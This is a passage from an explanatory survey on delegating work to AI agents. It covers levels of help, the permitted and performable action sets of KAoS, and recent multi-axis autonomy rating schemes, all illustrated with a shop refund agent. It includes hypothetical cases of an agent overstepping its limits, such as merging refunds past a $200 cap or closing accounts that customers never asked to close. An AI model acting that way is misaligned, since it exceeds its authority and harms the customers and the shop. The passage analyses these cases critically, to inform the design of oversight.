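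How much someone delegates depends on trust, and people can trust an agent in one respect but not in another. A supervisor who trusts the agent to make payments but not to judge claims can delegate only the payments. Falcone and Castelfranchi (2001), in *The Human in the Loop of a Delegated Agent*, explain why either side might adjust the arrangement. The delegator adjusts it when its trust in the agent changes, and the agent does so when it has more or less confidence in itself or the circumstances than the delegator has. For example, the refund agent might pass a suspicious $150 claim to the supervisor although it could decide alone. The paper presents a theory of what the parties can adjust and why, but no experiments to show which adjustments work best.

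### Help beyond the request

An agent that understands why the delegator wants something can often do better than follow the instruction exactly. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish five levels of help. Suppose the supervisor tells the refund agent to refund $80 for a broken kettle to the card the customer paid with.

| Level | Relation to the instruction | What the refund agent might do |
|---|---|---|
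| Literal help | Does exactly what the delegator asked | Pays $80 to the card |
| Overhelp | Does more, within the same plan | Pays $80 to the card and also refunds the $12 delivery charge |
| Critical help | Achieves the result in a different way | Finds that the card has expired and pays $80 into her bank account |
| Critical overhelp | Does more and changes the plan | Pays $92 into her bank account |
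| Hyper-critical help | Serves an interest that the delegator overlooked, without fully achieving the result | Finds two earlier refunds for the same kettle and withholds the money |

At every level above literal help, the agent does something other than what the delegator asked. Falcone and Castelfranchi think this normally causes no real conflict, because the agent means to help and the delegator expects some initiative. In their terms, the delegator has *entitled* the agent to act when both know that the delegator is committed not to object or be surprised.

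Conflict arises when the help damages the delegator's goals. The agent may not know about other parts of the plan. If the supervisor has already asked the bookkeeper to refund the delivery charge and the agent refunds it too, the customer gets $12 twice. The agent and the supervisor may also disagree about what an action will achieve. For example, the agent expects the bank transfer to reach the customer, while the supervisor knows that the account on file belongs to the customer's former husband.

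Help can also cause a conflict when it damages nothing. Suppose the customer also returned a $150 toaster that week, and the agent combines it with the kettle in a single refund of $230. The shop may owe her the full amount, but the agent's limit for a single refund is $200. Falcone and Castelfranchi recognize such conflicts over role and status but place them outside their analysis, which deals with plans. Refunding the $12 and refunding the toaster are both overhelp, but only the toaster takes the agent over its limit. A level of help therefore describes how far an agent has departed from a request, but not whether it had permission to do so.

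The two theories also disagree about help that does stay within the agent's authority. Falcone and Castelfranchi want a real collaborator rather than a simple tool, though they note that a more intelligent agent is less quickly obedient and more likely to do something unexpected. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, on the other hand, treats unnecessary extra work as a loss. It has a rule for any two permitted behaviors, b and b′:

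If sat(b) ≥ sat_min, sat(b′) ≥ sat_min and c(b) ≤ c(b′), then V(b) ≥ V(b′)

- sat(b) is how well behavior b meets the requirements of the task, and sat_min is the level that counts as good enough.
- c(b) is the footprint of b, meaning the changes it makes, the resources it uses, how hard it is to reverse and the burden it leaves behind.
- V(b) is the value by which the agent chooses.

If two behaviors are both good enough, the agent must not prefer the one with the larger footprint. Paying $80 is enough to carry out the supervisor's instruction, so paying the extra $12 would count against the agent unless the shop had already told it to return delivery charges. This seems the better default for payments, because a payment is hard to get back and the agent can easily suggest the extra $12 to the supervisor.

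### Two definitions without degrees

Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish executive autonomy (carrying out a fixed plan), planning autonomy (choosing the plan) and goal autonomy (having or finding goals of one's own). They leave goal autonomy aside because they are interested in agents that serve someone else's goals.

Luck and colleagues take the opposite approach. In *Autonomy*, an agent either can generate its own goals or cannot, so autonomy has no degrees. They define three kinds of thing, each a special case of the one before:

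- An object is anything with capabilities.
- An agent is an object with at least one goal.
- An autonomous agent is an agent with at least one motivation.

"Agent" has an unusually wide meaning here. A knife is an agent while someone cuts a steak with it, because it serves that person's goal. A motivation is a lasting drive that produces goals. Greed, for example, can produce the goal of robbing a bank, though greed itself doesn't describe anything to achieve. In the formal model, each motivation has a kind, a strength, and a marker for whether the strength is fixed. Hunger's strength varies, rising while the agent goes without food and falling when it eats.

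The argument for making goal generation basic is that goals have to come from somewhere. A tool gets its goal from its user, who may have got it from an employer. This chain can't go back forever, so it must start with someone who generates goals instead of adopting them.

On this definition, relying on others doesn't make an agent less autonomous. An autonomous agent may choose to put itself under someone's authority when that serves its interests, as people do when they defer to an expert. But others have to persuade it to adopt a goal. By definition, nobody can control its autonomy from outside, so a designer can only give it suitable motivations. Luck and colleagues accept that independence, which has degrees, is a useful practical approximation of autonomy. They also warn that autonomy as they define it could be very dangerous in an agent that controls missiles.

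Applying the definition to software is difficult because the result depends on how the developer writes the program. A developer who tells the refund agent to settle every request in the queue has given it a goal. Another developer might instead give the agent a drive to keep customers satisfied, which grows stronger with each complaint and produces the goal of settling requests. Only the second agent is autonomous under this definition, although the shop might not notice a difference on most days.

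*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* also has no degrees of autonomy, but its test concerns authority. An agent is autonomous if it has no operative mandate, written J = ∅, and delegated if it has one. A mandate is a record of what the agent may do for a principal, who creates it by authorizing the agent and can revoke it. A self-driving car is therefore a delegated agent as long as its owner sets the destination and can override the trip. An agent whose builder gave it goals but kept no authority over it is autonomous from the start. The thermostat is neither, because it never weighs what matters in a situation and so isn't an agent. Its temperature setting still counts as a minimal mandate, so the paper calls the thermostat a "delegated system".

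The theory distinguishes the mandate from the origin of the goals and from ownership. The owner is whoever keeps the agent running and can shut it down. Different parties can hold these roles. For example, if a software vendor runs the shop's refund agent, the shop can revoke the agent's authority to pay refunds, and the vendor can shut the agent down.

Now suppose that the shop owns the agent and wrote its goals, but has lost every password to the server it runs on and can no longer stop it. The two definitions then give these answers:

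| What the shop wrote | Does the shop still hold a mandate over the agent? | Luck and colleagues | *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals only | Yes | Not autonomous | Delegated |
| Goals only | No | Not autonomous | Autonomous |
| Goals, and motivations that generate more | Yes | Autonomous | Delegated |
| Goals, and motivations that generate more | No | Autonomous | Autonomous |

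The answers would be the same if the shop still had its passwords. For Luck and colleagues, only the source of the goals matters. In the 2026 theory, the mandate concerns what the agent is entitled to do, so it can be in force even if the shop has no practical way to stop the agent. If the shop revokes the mandate, the agent becomes autonomous by definition, even if it behaves as before. The principal is responsible for the agent's behavior while the mandate is in force, and the owner is responsible afterwards. The shop is both principal and owner here, but if a vendor owned the agent, revoking the mandate would move responsibility from the shop to the vendor.

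Barber and Martin's measure doesn't reflect the lost passwords either, because switching an agent off doesn't tell it how to pursue its goal. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* therefore separately requires every agent, autonomous or delegated, to have an identifiable owner who can shut it down without the agent being able to bypass the shutdown.

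## What an agent can do, may do and must do

After deciding who approves a refund and who makes the payment, the shop must decide which actions the agent may take at all. *Dimensions of Adjustable Autonomy and Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (Bradshaw, Jung and colleagues, 2004) represents the two senses of autonomy as separate sets of actions, one for those an agent is able to perform and one for those the rules allow. The same group used this model in the KAoS system. *An Ontology-Based Representation for Policy-Governed Adjustable Autonomy* (Jung, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) explains how KAoS stores rules and handles conflicts between them.

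### The sets

In set notation, the model describes an agent A in a given situation as follows:

- T, the *potential actions*: every action that the designers have listed for any actor.
- P, the *possible actions*: the members of T that someone could plausibly carry out in the present situation.
- C(A), the *performable actions*: the members of P that A is capable of carrying out by itself.
- M(A), the *permitted actions*: the members of T that the rules allow A to carry out.
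- V(A) = P ∩ M(A), the *available actions*: those that are both possible and permitted.
- I(A) = V(A) ∩ C(A), the *independently achievable actions*: the available actions that A can carry out by itself.
- J(A, B), the *jointly achievable actions*: here, the available actions that A can carry out only together with another actor, B.
- O(A), the *obligated actions*: those that the rules require of A.

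An action is possible if the situation lets anybody do it, and performable if this particular agent can do it. Jung and colleagues divide capability into abilities (the actor's own knowledge and skills) and resources (everything else it can currently use). Johnson and colleagues (2014) describe a drink-fetching robot that may know the way to the refrigerator and be able to pick up a can, but have too little battery charge for the trip or be too slow to finish it in 30 seconds.

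Designers don't have to list everything an agent might do. T only needs the actions that matter for some rule.

### The refund agent's sets

Suppose the shop lists six potential actions. The warehouse is shut today, so nobody can ship anything. The agent has no login for the accounts program, so it can close an account only by preparing the form and passing it to the supervisor, who enters it. The rules permit everything except refunds above $200.

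| Action | Possible now | Performable by the agent alone | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refund up to $200 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refund above $200 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Message the customer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Close an account | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ship a replacement | No | No | Yes |

The available actions are those with a "yes" under both "possible" and "permitted":

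V = {look up, refund up to $200, message, close an account}

Three of these are also performable by the agent alone:

I = {look up, refund up to $200, message}

That leaves closing an account, which the agent can achieve only jointly with the supervisor.

Shipping a replacement and refunding more than $200 are both unavailable, but for different reasons. The agent has permission to ship and can do so once the warehouse opens, without any change to the rules. The agent is able to make a large refund, and only a rule prevents it. If the software that applies the rule fails, or someone deletes the rule by mistake, the agent can pay out $5,000 immediately.

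A principal can find all such cases by subtracting the permitted actions from the performable ones. Here C − M contains only the large refund. The shop could also have its bank reject any payment above $200 from the agent's account. That would remove the large refund from the performable set, and the limit would hold even if the rules contained a mistake. The missing login limits the agent in the same way, whether the shop withheld it on purpose or never created it.

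The result depends on how the designers divide up the actions. KAoS describes actions by their properties, such as time, destination or history, and a rule can apply to a limited range of values, so "refund above $200" can be an action of its own. To enforce the shop's other limit, $1,000 a day, the description of a refund must include what the agent has already paid that day. Otherwise, seven refunds of $150 would each be allowed as a "refund up to $200", even though they total $1,050.

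### Allow, forbid, require, waive

KAoS has four types of rule:

| Type | KAoS term | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Positive authorization | It may close accounts. |
| Forbid | Negative authorization | It may not refund more than $200. |
| Require | Positive obligation | It must message the customer after every refund. |
| Waive | Negative obligation | It need not message a customer who is standing at the counter. |

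Waiving a requirement does not forbid the action, so the agent may still message the customer at the counter if it has a reason to. An obligation also has a trigger, the event that brings it into force. Here the trigger is a refund, so the agent's set of obligated actions is empty until it pays one.

A KAoS rule only limits or requires certain actions and leaves the agent to choose among the rest, unlike the policy that Friday's computer calculated. Jung and colleagues quote Sheridan on the advantage of this. Sheridan borrows a comparison from other researchers, in which a traveler with a map copes better with disturbances than one with a list of directions.

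Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues tested the rules on real robots in *A Semantically Rich Policy Based Approach to Robot Control* (2006). In a scenario for NASA, an astronaut on a simulated spacewalk asked a robot to take his picture. The robot was too far away to do so, and a rule forbade it to move because of an earlier task. Another rule required it to tell the astronaut about the failure. A third required it to check with the astronaut and then try to pass the task to an actor with the necessary capabilities. A second robot accepted the task, and a further rule made it beep before it set off.

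No rule in this scenario forbade taking pictures. The robot failed because it had to move first and did not have permission to. Permission for a task is therefore of little use without permission for its steps. The shop could make the same mistake by allowing the agent to issue refunds but forbidding it to open the payment records it needs.

The robots' own software only had to handle moving, beeping and taking a picture, because the operator's rules covered the rest. A rule can also apply to a whole class of actors and actions. For example, "Robots must warn before moving" also covers robots that join the team later, and it lets one robot beep while another flashes its lights. The demonstration shows that an operator can add such rules without rewriting the robots' code, but it doesn't measure whether they improved the team's work.

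In this system, an action goes ahead unchanged if no current rule applies to it. This is practical for robots with a few well-understood behaviors, but riskier for an agent with many possible actions, because any action the designers forgot to write a rule for is in effect permitted.

### When rules conflict

Rules can conflict in three ways. One rule may allow what another forbids, require what another waives, or require what another forbids. In an example of the third, the shop might require a message after every refund and forbid messages to customers who are suing it. If the agent refunds one of those customers, it must break one of the rules.

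KAoS checks for such overlaps whenever an administrator adds or changes a rule. It gives precedence to the rule with the higher priority number, breaks ties in favor of the more recently updated rule, and prompts the administrator if the conflict remains. The administrator can delete one rule, change the priorities, or have the system narrow one rule until the two no longer overlap. In the shop's case, the narrowed rule would require a message after every refund except those to customers who are suing. Breaking ties by date is convenient, but it lets a permission someone adds in a hurry override an older prohibition of equal priority.

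Some combinations of rules cause problems even when the rules don't contradict each other. Jung and colleagues describe one rule that forbids members of a group to communicate with each other and another that forbids them to communicate with anyone outside it. Each rule may be reasonable, but together they forbid the members to communicate at all. Rules may also require an actor to do more than it can, because its resources are already committed elsewhere. In the notation above, every member of O should also be in I or J. In 2004, KAoS did not yet warn about the first problem or suggest how to relax rules in the second, but both features were planned.

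An agent can also consult the rules before it acts to find out whether an action is permitted, what obligations would follow, or how to change a forbidden action into a permitted one. Changing the action needs care, because the easiest way to make a $230 refund comply with a $200 limit is to pay $200, which leaves the customer $30 short.

### Four ways to adjust autonomy

Freedom and capability each have a limiting case. An actor with absolute freedom has no rules, so every possible action is available to it and none is required. An actor with absolute capability can perform every possible action by itself. An actor with both has absolute autonomy, and I(A) then equals P. A refund agent with no rules would have absolute freedom but would still need the supervisor to close an account.

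Real agents fall short of these limits, and a principal can move them in either direction by adjusting permissions, obligations, possibilities or capabilities. The table shows how one adjustment of each kind would change the refund agent's original sets.

| What changes | What the shop does | Available actions | Achievable alone | Achievable only with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 4 | 3 | Close an account |
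| Permissions | Allows refunds above $200 | 5 | 4 | Close an account |
| Possibilities | Opens the warehouse, where staff pack the parcels | 5 | 3 | Close an account, ship a replacement |
| Capabilities | Gives the agent a login for the accounts program | 4 | 4 | None |
| Obligations | Waives the message after each refund | 4 | 3 | Close an account |

Waiving the required message can free the agent to do other things, because obligations use up resources. If the agent can send 100 messages an hour and has paid 100 refunds in the past hour, the messages required for those refunds have used its whole allowance. It then cannot message anyone else until the next hour. Without the obligation, it could have used those messages to answer customers' questions.

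An agent can also achieve more jointly with other people, and Jung and colleagues suggest making such outside help available. If the only supervisor who can help is on leave, closing an account is still possible and permitted in principle, but the agent can't do it until the shop names a deputy.

This idea of adjustable autonomy is broader than the one in *Coactive Design*, where an adjustment changes only self-directedness. The shop can change a permission or an obligation by declaring a new rule, and a KAoS component called Kaa can make some of these changes automatically. Opening a warehouse or finding a deputy takes longer. A principal who wants to restrict an agent quickly will therefore usually start with the rules, even where removing a capability would be safer.

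### Why "more autonomy" is ambiguous

The higher refund limit adds a large refund to the actions the agent can achieve alone, and the new login adds closing an account. Both changes raise the number of such actions from three to four, but they aren't equivalent. Jung and colleagues conclude that autonomy has too many dimensions to even try to place "more" and "less" on a single continuum.

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, show the same problem in a variant of Sheridan and Verplank's sixth level. The computer can find the options, choose one, carry it out and report, but does each only when the human asks. This machine is in the middle of the scale, even though it is fully self-sufficient, since it can do all the work, and has no self-directedness, since the human initiates everything. Johnson and colleagues also question the order of the levels because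 a machine that only decides which options to present may control the outcome if the human has no other source of information.

The sets still allow some comparisons. If one agent can achieve on its own everything that another can achieve on its own, and something more, the first is more autonomous in that respect. This remains true however finely the designers divide the actions, whereas the counts change if someone splits "refund above $200" into two ranges. Many pairs of agents can't be compared this way because each can do something the other can't. A principal then has to decide which of those actions matters more.

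More autonomy isn't always better, because people may trust an agent too much. Jung and colleagues want adjustments to balance the convenience of delegating everything against the comfort of keeping tasks the agent can't be trusted with. They add that people also keep tasks for reasons other than distrust. Some drivers, for example, prefer a manual gearbox because they enjoy using it.

### What ability and freedom leave out

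Some of the KAoS researchers, including Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich, later came to think that ability and freedom were not enough. *Coactive Design*, which they wrote with Johnson and others, keeps these two dimensions and adds a third, support for interdependence. This covers how well an agent supports others who depend on it and how well it deals with its own dependence on them.

In the table, the new login is a clear gain because the agent can now close accounts without help. But the supervisor now knows less about what the agent is doing. When she entered the forms herself, she saw why customers were leaving, and she might have noticed that the agent was closing the accounts of people who had only asked to stop receiving advertisements. In 2011, Johnson and colleagues made a similar point about a computer that may choose an action without waiting for a request. The human can no longer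 direct the choice or see the options.

Members of a team can depend on one another in two ways. A dependence is *hard* if the activity can't go ahead without what the other party provides, and *soft* if the other party's contribution is optional. A robot entering a room with one door has a hard dependence on that door. If there are two doors, it has a soft dependence on each. Dependence on useful information, such as a colleague's message that she is running late, is also soft.

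Frasheri, Cürüklü and Ekström, in *Analysis of Perceived Helpfulness in Adaptive Autonomous Agent Populations*, distinguish hard from soft dependences by whether the task's success depends on them. An agent's dependence on a warning about a fire in a corridor is hard, because the warning may determine whether the task succeeds. Its dependence on a message that a path is blocked is soft, because the message usually only saves time. The same kind of message can therefore create a hard or a soft dependence, depending on the situation. Several soft dependences can also together form a hard one. If the shop has two supervisors who can enter the agent's forms, the agent doesn't need either one in particular, but it does need at least one of them.

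The early evidence for the importance of soft dependence is slight. For the 2010 paper, Johnson and colleagues ran a pilot study with twelve people, who worked in teams of two to eight. The teams had to find colored blocks in a simulated building with nine rooms and deliver them in a set order. Each player could see only the room they were in. About 60% of what the players said to each other was progress updates and block locations, and the share grew as the required order became more complex. Players could have finished without much of this talk, so they evidently found it useful. But the teams contained no artificial agents, and the amount of talk doesn't show how much it improved the results. Johnson and colleagues draw no firm conclusions from the pilot.

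### How far joint actions answer the objection

The 2004 model can represent hard dependence. Closing an account is jointly achievable, so the agent's sets show that it needs the supervisor. They don't show what the supervisor has to contribute or what she needs in return. Johnson and colleagues illustrated the second gap in 2014 with a blind person and a guide dog. The person depends on the dog to find a safe path, but once they work together, someone also has to control where the dog leads. That need for control arises only because the person relies on the dog. In the shop, the agent needs the supervisor to enter the form, and she needs the agent to explain why the account should be closed.

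Soft dependence is harder to represent in the 2004 sets. The agent can pay a small refund by itself, so the action is independently achievable and the sets show no role for anyone else. Yet the bookkeeper may know that a whole batch of kettles was faulty, which would save the agent from questioning each customer. The 2014 paper has a table for finding such cases. For each task, designers rate whether an actor can do it reliably, can do it unreliably, has some but not enough of the capacity it needs, or has none. They then rate whether each of the others could provide something essential, make the work more reliable, make it more efficient, or not help at all. An agent that usually recognizes a faked photo is rated as able to do the task unreliably. In the 2004 sets, judging photos is either performable or not, so the designers would have to decide how many mistakes an agent can make and still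 count as able to do it.

Rules can cover part of this gap. The NASA robots had to report failures and warn before moving, and both duties help people who could often manage without them. The shop could likewise require the bookkeeper to announce faulty batches. But an announcement is useful only if the agent can use it, and Johnson and colleagues stress that support works only if one side can give it and the other can accept it. Designers could add "take advice from the bookkeeper" to the list of potential actions and then ask whether the agent can perform it. So the sets can represent a good deal of interdependence if designers think to look for it, and coactive design mainly adds a method for doing that.

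Joint achievability also doesn't guarantee that the other party will help. In simulations by Frasheri and colleagues, each agent's willingness to help is a probability, and an agent that accepts a request permanently abandons its current task. Agents completed more tasks when they were willing to help, but only if the need for help was low. The shop's supervisor faces a similar choice when the agent sends her a form while she is dealing with a customer. She is able and permitted to enter the form, but the account will stay open until she decides that doing so is worth the interruption.

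## Scales with more than one axis for AI agents

A set of permitted actions is exact but long. A company that has to approve hundreds of AI agents may want a short rating that lawyers and risk managers can use as well as engineers. Several schemes from 2025 and 2026 therefore grade agents in levels, as Sheridan and Verplank did, but most use more than one scale.

### Five roles for the user

The five user roles in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* still form a single scale.

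| Level | User's role | What the user does | Control the agent must offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for parts of it | The user starts or approves each action |
| L2 | Collaborator | Works alongside the agent and can edit its work or take over | Handover in both directions |
| L3 | Consultant | Gives advice and requests changes, but may have no way to take over | Ways to give detailed feedback |
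| L4 | Approver | Approves consequential actions and helps when the agent is stuck | Approval requests, on conditions the user can set |
| L5 | Observer | Reads the activity logs | An emergency off switch |

Feng, McDonald and Zhang illustrate all five levels with one imaginary agent that is asked for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. The model, tools and request stay the same at every level, and only the user's role changes. At L1, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search queries. At L4, the agent chooses the datasets itself and asks the user only for things like a password.

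They define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which may be another AI agent. For the refund agent, the user would be the customer, who controls nothing, and not the supervisor who approves large refunds. If we treat the supervisor as the user instead, the agent is at L4.

The levels could also be used in *autonomy certificates*, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. A developer would submit the agent to an outside body with an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The outside body would run its own tests before issuing the certificate. Adding a tool would invalidate the certificate, so the shop would have to renew it after giving the refund agent a login for the accounts program.

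In the proposed test, the agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is rated L5. Otherwise, a standby user gives a little more help in each round, beginning with simple approvals, until the agent passes. The amount of help it needed determines its level.

This makes the rating depend on capability again. Suppose two refund agents ask for approval under identical rules, but the weaker one also needs advice about faked photos to reach the success rate. It would get L3 and the stronger one L4, although their developers gave the user the same role. The test also finds the least help an agent needs to succeed. It doesn't show that the agent will ask for that help once deployed, which a certificate would have to guarantee.

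*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the five levels to 30 widely used agents and found that most span a range. ChatGPT Agent runs from L2 to L4. HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, is at L1 to L3 while someone designs an agent and at L5 once that agent runs on automatic triggers. A certificate for the maximum level would cover such products, but it wouldn't show users which requests will make the agent act alone.

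### Capability and permission at ExxonMobil

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil, 2026) uses separate scales to rate what an agent can do and what it is allowed to do. It compares an agent to an employee who is fully able to do a task but still needs approval for it.

| Level | Capability (C) | Allowed autonomy (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognizes patterns or returns a result when called | Carries out one bounded task each time a person calls it |
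| 2 | Reasons well enough to advise people | Only recommends, and people carry everything out |
| 3 | Plans and uses tools to complete a task that a person has defined | Carries out multi-step work under supervision, with approval, reversibility or another safeguard for its actions |
| 4 | Works out for itself how to reach an open-ended goal | Pursues a goal within fixed limits, and nobody approves single actions |
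| 5 | Monitors and adapts well enough to run a whole operation | Runs an operation under policies that people set in advance |

An agent's capability level limits how much autonomy it may have. A C3 agent, for example, may operate at A3 or below. This rule permits 15 of the 25 combinations of capability and autonomy. Reviewers rate the agent's capability, then use the company's existing risk questionnaire to decide whether the risk at a given level of autonomy is acceptable. If it isn't, they choose a lower level. An agent that is too risky even at A1 needs a redesign.

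One of ExxonMobil's agents repairs gaps in drilling sensor data. When someone asks it to "find and fix data gaps", a coordinating program calls one specialist agent to find the gap, another to work out the cause from the logs, and a third to start a repair job. Each specialist is at C3, but Zheng and colleagues rate the whole system C4 because together the parts turn a goal into a plan and carry it out. The company still holds it at A3 because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt data that other systems rely on.

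They justify A3 partly by saying that people can reverse the repairs. But they also warn that a bad repair can lower the quality of the data without anyone noticing. People can only reverse errors they notice, so the safety of A3 depends on how carefully the supervisor checks the results.

The second example is an assistant for oil-field engineers, who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is at C3, but the company allows it only to give advice (A2). If an engineer installs equipment of the wrong size in a well, the mistake is largely irreversible.

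The two lowest levels of allowed autonomy are in an odd order. At A1, the refund agent can pay $80 if the supervisor tells it to. At A2, the agent may only recommend the payment, and the supervisor has to make it herself. Reviewers who moved the agent from A2 down to A1 to reduce the risk would give it permission to pay.

### Involvement and reach

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, combine the five user roles with five levels of *agency*, which is what an agent can perceive and affect:

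1. The agent works only with the material someone gives it.
2. It can also use safe internal tools, such as a program that checks forms for missing fields.
3. It can read outside sources but can't change them.
4. It can make outside changes that are cheap to undo, such as saving a draft.
5. It can make outside changes that are costly to undo, such as payments.

An agent that monitors new legislation all day and writes summaries has high autonomy but only read access. An agent that updates official records, but only when a person triggers each step, has low autonomy and high agency. Safin and Balta consider both kinds of agent practical, even in regulated work. They are more doubtful about agents with both high autonomy and high agency.

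Whether someone can undo an action depends on the action, not on who approved it. A refund is just as hard to get back if the supervisor agreed to it. One design consequence is *write staging*, in which the agent creates a pending record that becomes final only in a second step. For example, the refund agent could put its refunds in a queue that the bank pays at six o'clock. If someone spots a wrong refund before then, they can cancel it with a click. Until six, the refund counts as level 4 instead of level 5, so the shop might be willing to let the agent queue refunds without approval.

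Staging refunds in a queue helps only if someone checks them before they go out. Otherwise, it just delays the mistakes. But if the supervisor has to release every refund, the shop has in effect added an approval step, and the agent has lost autonomy as well as agency.

In one of Safin and Balta's examples, an agent at a public organization decides which department should handle each incoming document and emails it there. At first, an employee had to approve every email. Once the classification became accurate enough, the organization dropped that step, and now only uncertain cases go to a person. Safin and Balta rate the emails as level 4, partly because the recipients can catch mistakes. Another reviewer might well choose level 5, because the wrong department can forward a document to the right one, but its staff will already have read the personal data in it.

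### Profiles with four properties

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade four properties from 0 to 5:

- *Autonomy* runs from a system that acts only as its principal dictates to one that performs all tasks without oversight.
- *Efficacy* measures how strongly an agent affects its environment and how much that environment matters to people.
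- *Goal complexity* runs from having no goal, through a single goal with a direct path, to many subgoals that the agent must balance. At grade 5 the agent also generates goals of its own.
- *Generality* runs from no tasks at all, through a single task, to everything that people can do with their minds.

The efficacy grade combines two scales. One is the agent's impact, which may be constrained, intermediate or comprehensive. The other is its environment, which may be simulated, mediated (the agent affects the world only through people) or physical. Constrained impact in a simulation gets 1, and each step up on either scale adds 1. An agent that can only observe gets 0. Grade 3 can therefore mean complete control of a simulated world or a small effect on the physical one.

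The refund agent doesn't fit any of the three environments. Its payments are real, but they don't pass through a person or involve physical objects. This is a serious gap, since much of what today's agents do is change accounts, files and databases directly.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel graded four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
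| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Each property has its own grade, and the grades are not added up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is graded at least as high as ChatGPT-3.5 on every property, but neither Claude 3.5 Sonnet nor the Waymo car ranks above the other, because the car has more autonomy and efficacy but less generality. Each property is meant to guide a different decision. For instance, autonomy affects how closely people should monitor an agent, while generality affects whether rules for a single industry are enough.

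Researchers don't agree on how many properties a profile needs. Lassiter and Bent organize their survey, *Defining AI Agents* (2026), around five, including how well an agent learns. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) has seven.

### Whether the axes are independent

A designer can move an agent along either of Safin and Balta's two axes independently. Removing a tool lowers agency, and removing an approval step raises autonomy. Safin and Balta still call the axes coupled, because an agent with fewer human checks should usually have less agency. This is advice about which combinations are sensible, so the two scales can still be separate.

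The ExxonMobil rule caps a system's autonomy at its capability level, which works badly for simple machines. A thermostat is at C1 at best, so the cap would restrict it to A1, where it could act only when someone called on it. But thermostats run unattended for years, and few people worry about them. Zheng and colleagues say that a less capable system may have more freedom within a tight scope, but their cap still limits that freedom to the system's capability level. The cap makes more sense for open-ended work, where an agent meets situations that nobody planned for.

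Both of ExxonMobil's examples are one level below the cap, so in this sample of two, the capability level perfectly predicts the allowed level. Showing how much the second rating adds in practice would require many more agents.

The four properties in the profiles overlap more. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that better reasoning may raise both autonomy and goal complexity. The overlap arises because their autonomy grades describe what a system is *able* to do without its principal, which mixes ability with freedom. A better model could therefore raise the refund agent's autonomy grade even if the shop changed no permissions.

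### Whether reviewers agree

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, had three researchers read the code of ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for AI agents. The researchers scored five attributes of each application as lower, middle or higher in autonomy. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, was 0.64 overall, but it varied by attribute:

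| Attribute | Agreement |
|---|---|
| How the program directs its agents' interactions | 0.67 |
| How often the agents consult a human | 0.65 |
| What environment they run in | 0.60 |
| How well people can observe them | 0.47 |
| What actions they can take | 0.30 |

The raters agreed least about actions, the attribute closest to a list of what an agent can do. This may be partly statistical, because eight of the ten applications got the highest score for actions, and kappa tends to be low when one score dominates. But seven got the highest score for environment, where agreement was twice as high. Cihon and colleagues point out that developers can add their own tools or use other frameworks, which makes an agent's possible actions hard to see in the code.

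Reviewers may also disagree because they have looked at different evidence. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) used language models to judge how well-engineered 30 public agents were, not how autonomous they were. When the models judged the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 levels stayed the same, compared with only 11 of 22 when the evidence changed. If autonomy ratings behave similarly, a company could improve agreement by giving all its reviewers the same documents, though they might then all miss the same tool.

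Agreement can be very high when the limit is already in writing, though reviewers of a real agent usually have to discover its limits first. In *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), two researchers and an algorithm sorted software developers' written answers about how much autonomy they would accept from AI into five levels, with agreement of 0.93 on a similar measure.

Comparing ratings from different schemes is even harder. Staufer and colleagues equate grade 3 of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale with L2 of the user roles. But at grade 3 the agent does most tasks alone and needs its principal only for critical decisions, which sounds more like L3 or L4. Safin and Balta's version of L5 lets the human intervene, whereas the original L5 offers only an off switch.

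Most of the schemes have had little testing on real systems:

| Scheme | Real systems rated | Who rated them |
|---|---|---|
| Five user roles | 30 | Staufer and colleagues, from public information, with a second person checking each entry |
| Code inspection | 10 | Three researchers, with the agreement shown above |
| *The Autonomous Agency Scale* | 6 | One rater for each assessment, in one case the system's own developer |
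| Four-property profiles | 4 | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel |
| Capability and allowed autonomy | 2 | Zheng and colleagues, at their own company |
| Autonomy and agency | 2 | Safin and Balta |

Only the code inspection measured how closely independent raters agreed about an agent's autonomy. Zheng and colleagues want different reviewers to reach consistent conclusions, but they leave it to future work to study how those judgments vary.

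### What a level leaves out

Bradshaw and colleagues call it a myth that autonomy has only one dimension, and another myth that it comes in clearly separated levels. The schemes with several axes avoid the first myth but still rely on levels.

Suppose the shop also has a pricing agent. It may change any price by up to 10% a day without asking, and needs approval for anything more. The shop sells $50,000 worth of goods a day.

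| | Refund agent | Pricing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | L4 | L4 |
| Agency | 5, because payments are costly to undo | 4, because staff can easily change a price back |
| May do without asking | Look up an order, refund up to $200, message the customer | Look up an item, change a price by up to 10% |
| Largest loss from mistakes in one day | $1,000 | $5,000, if it cuts every price by 10% and sales volume stays the same |

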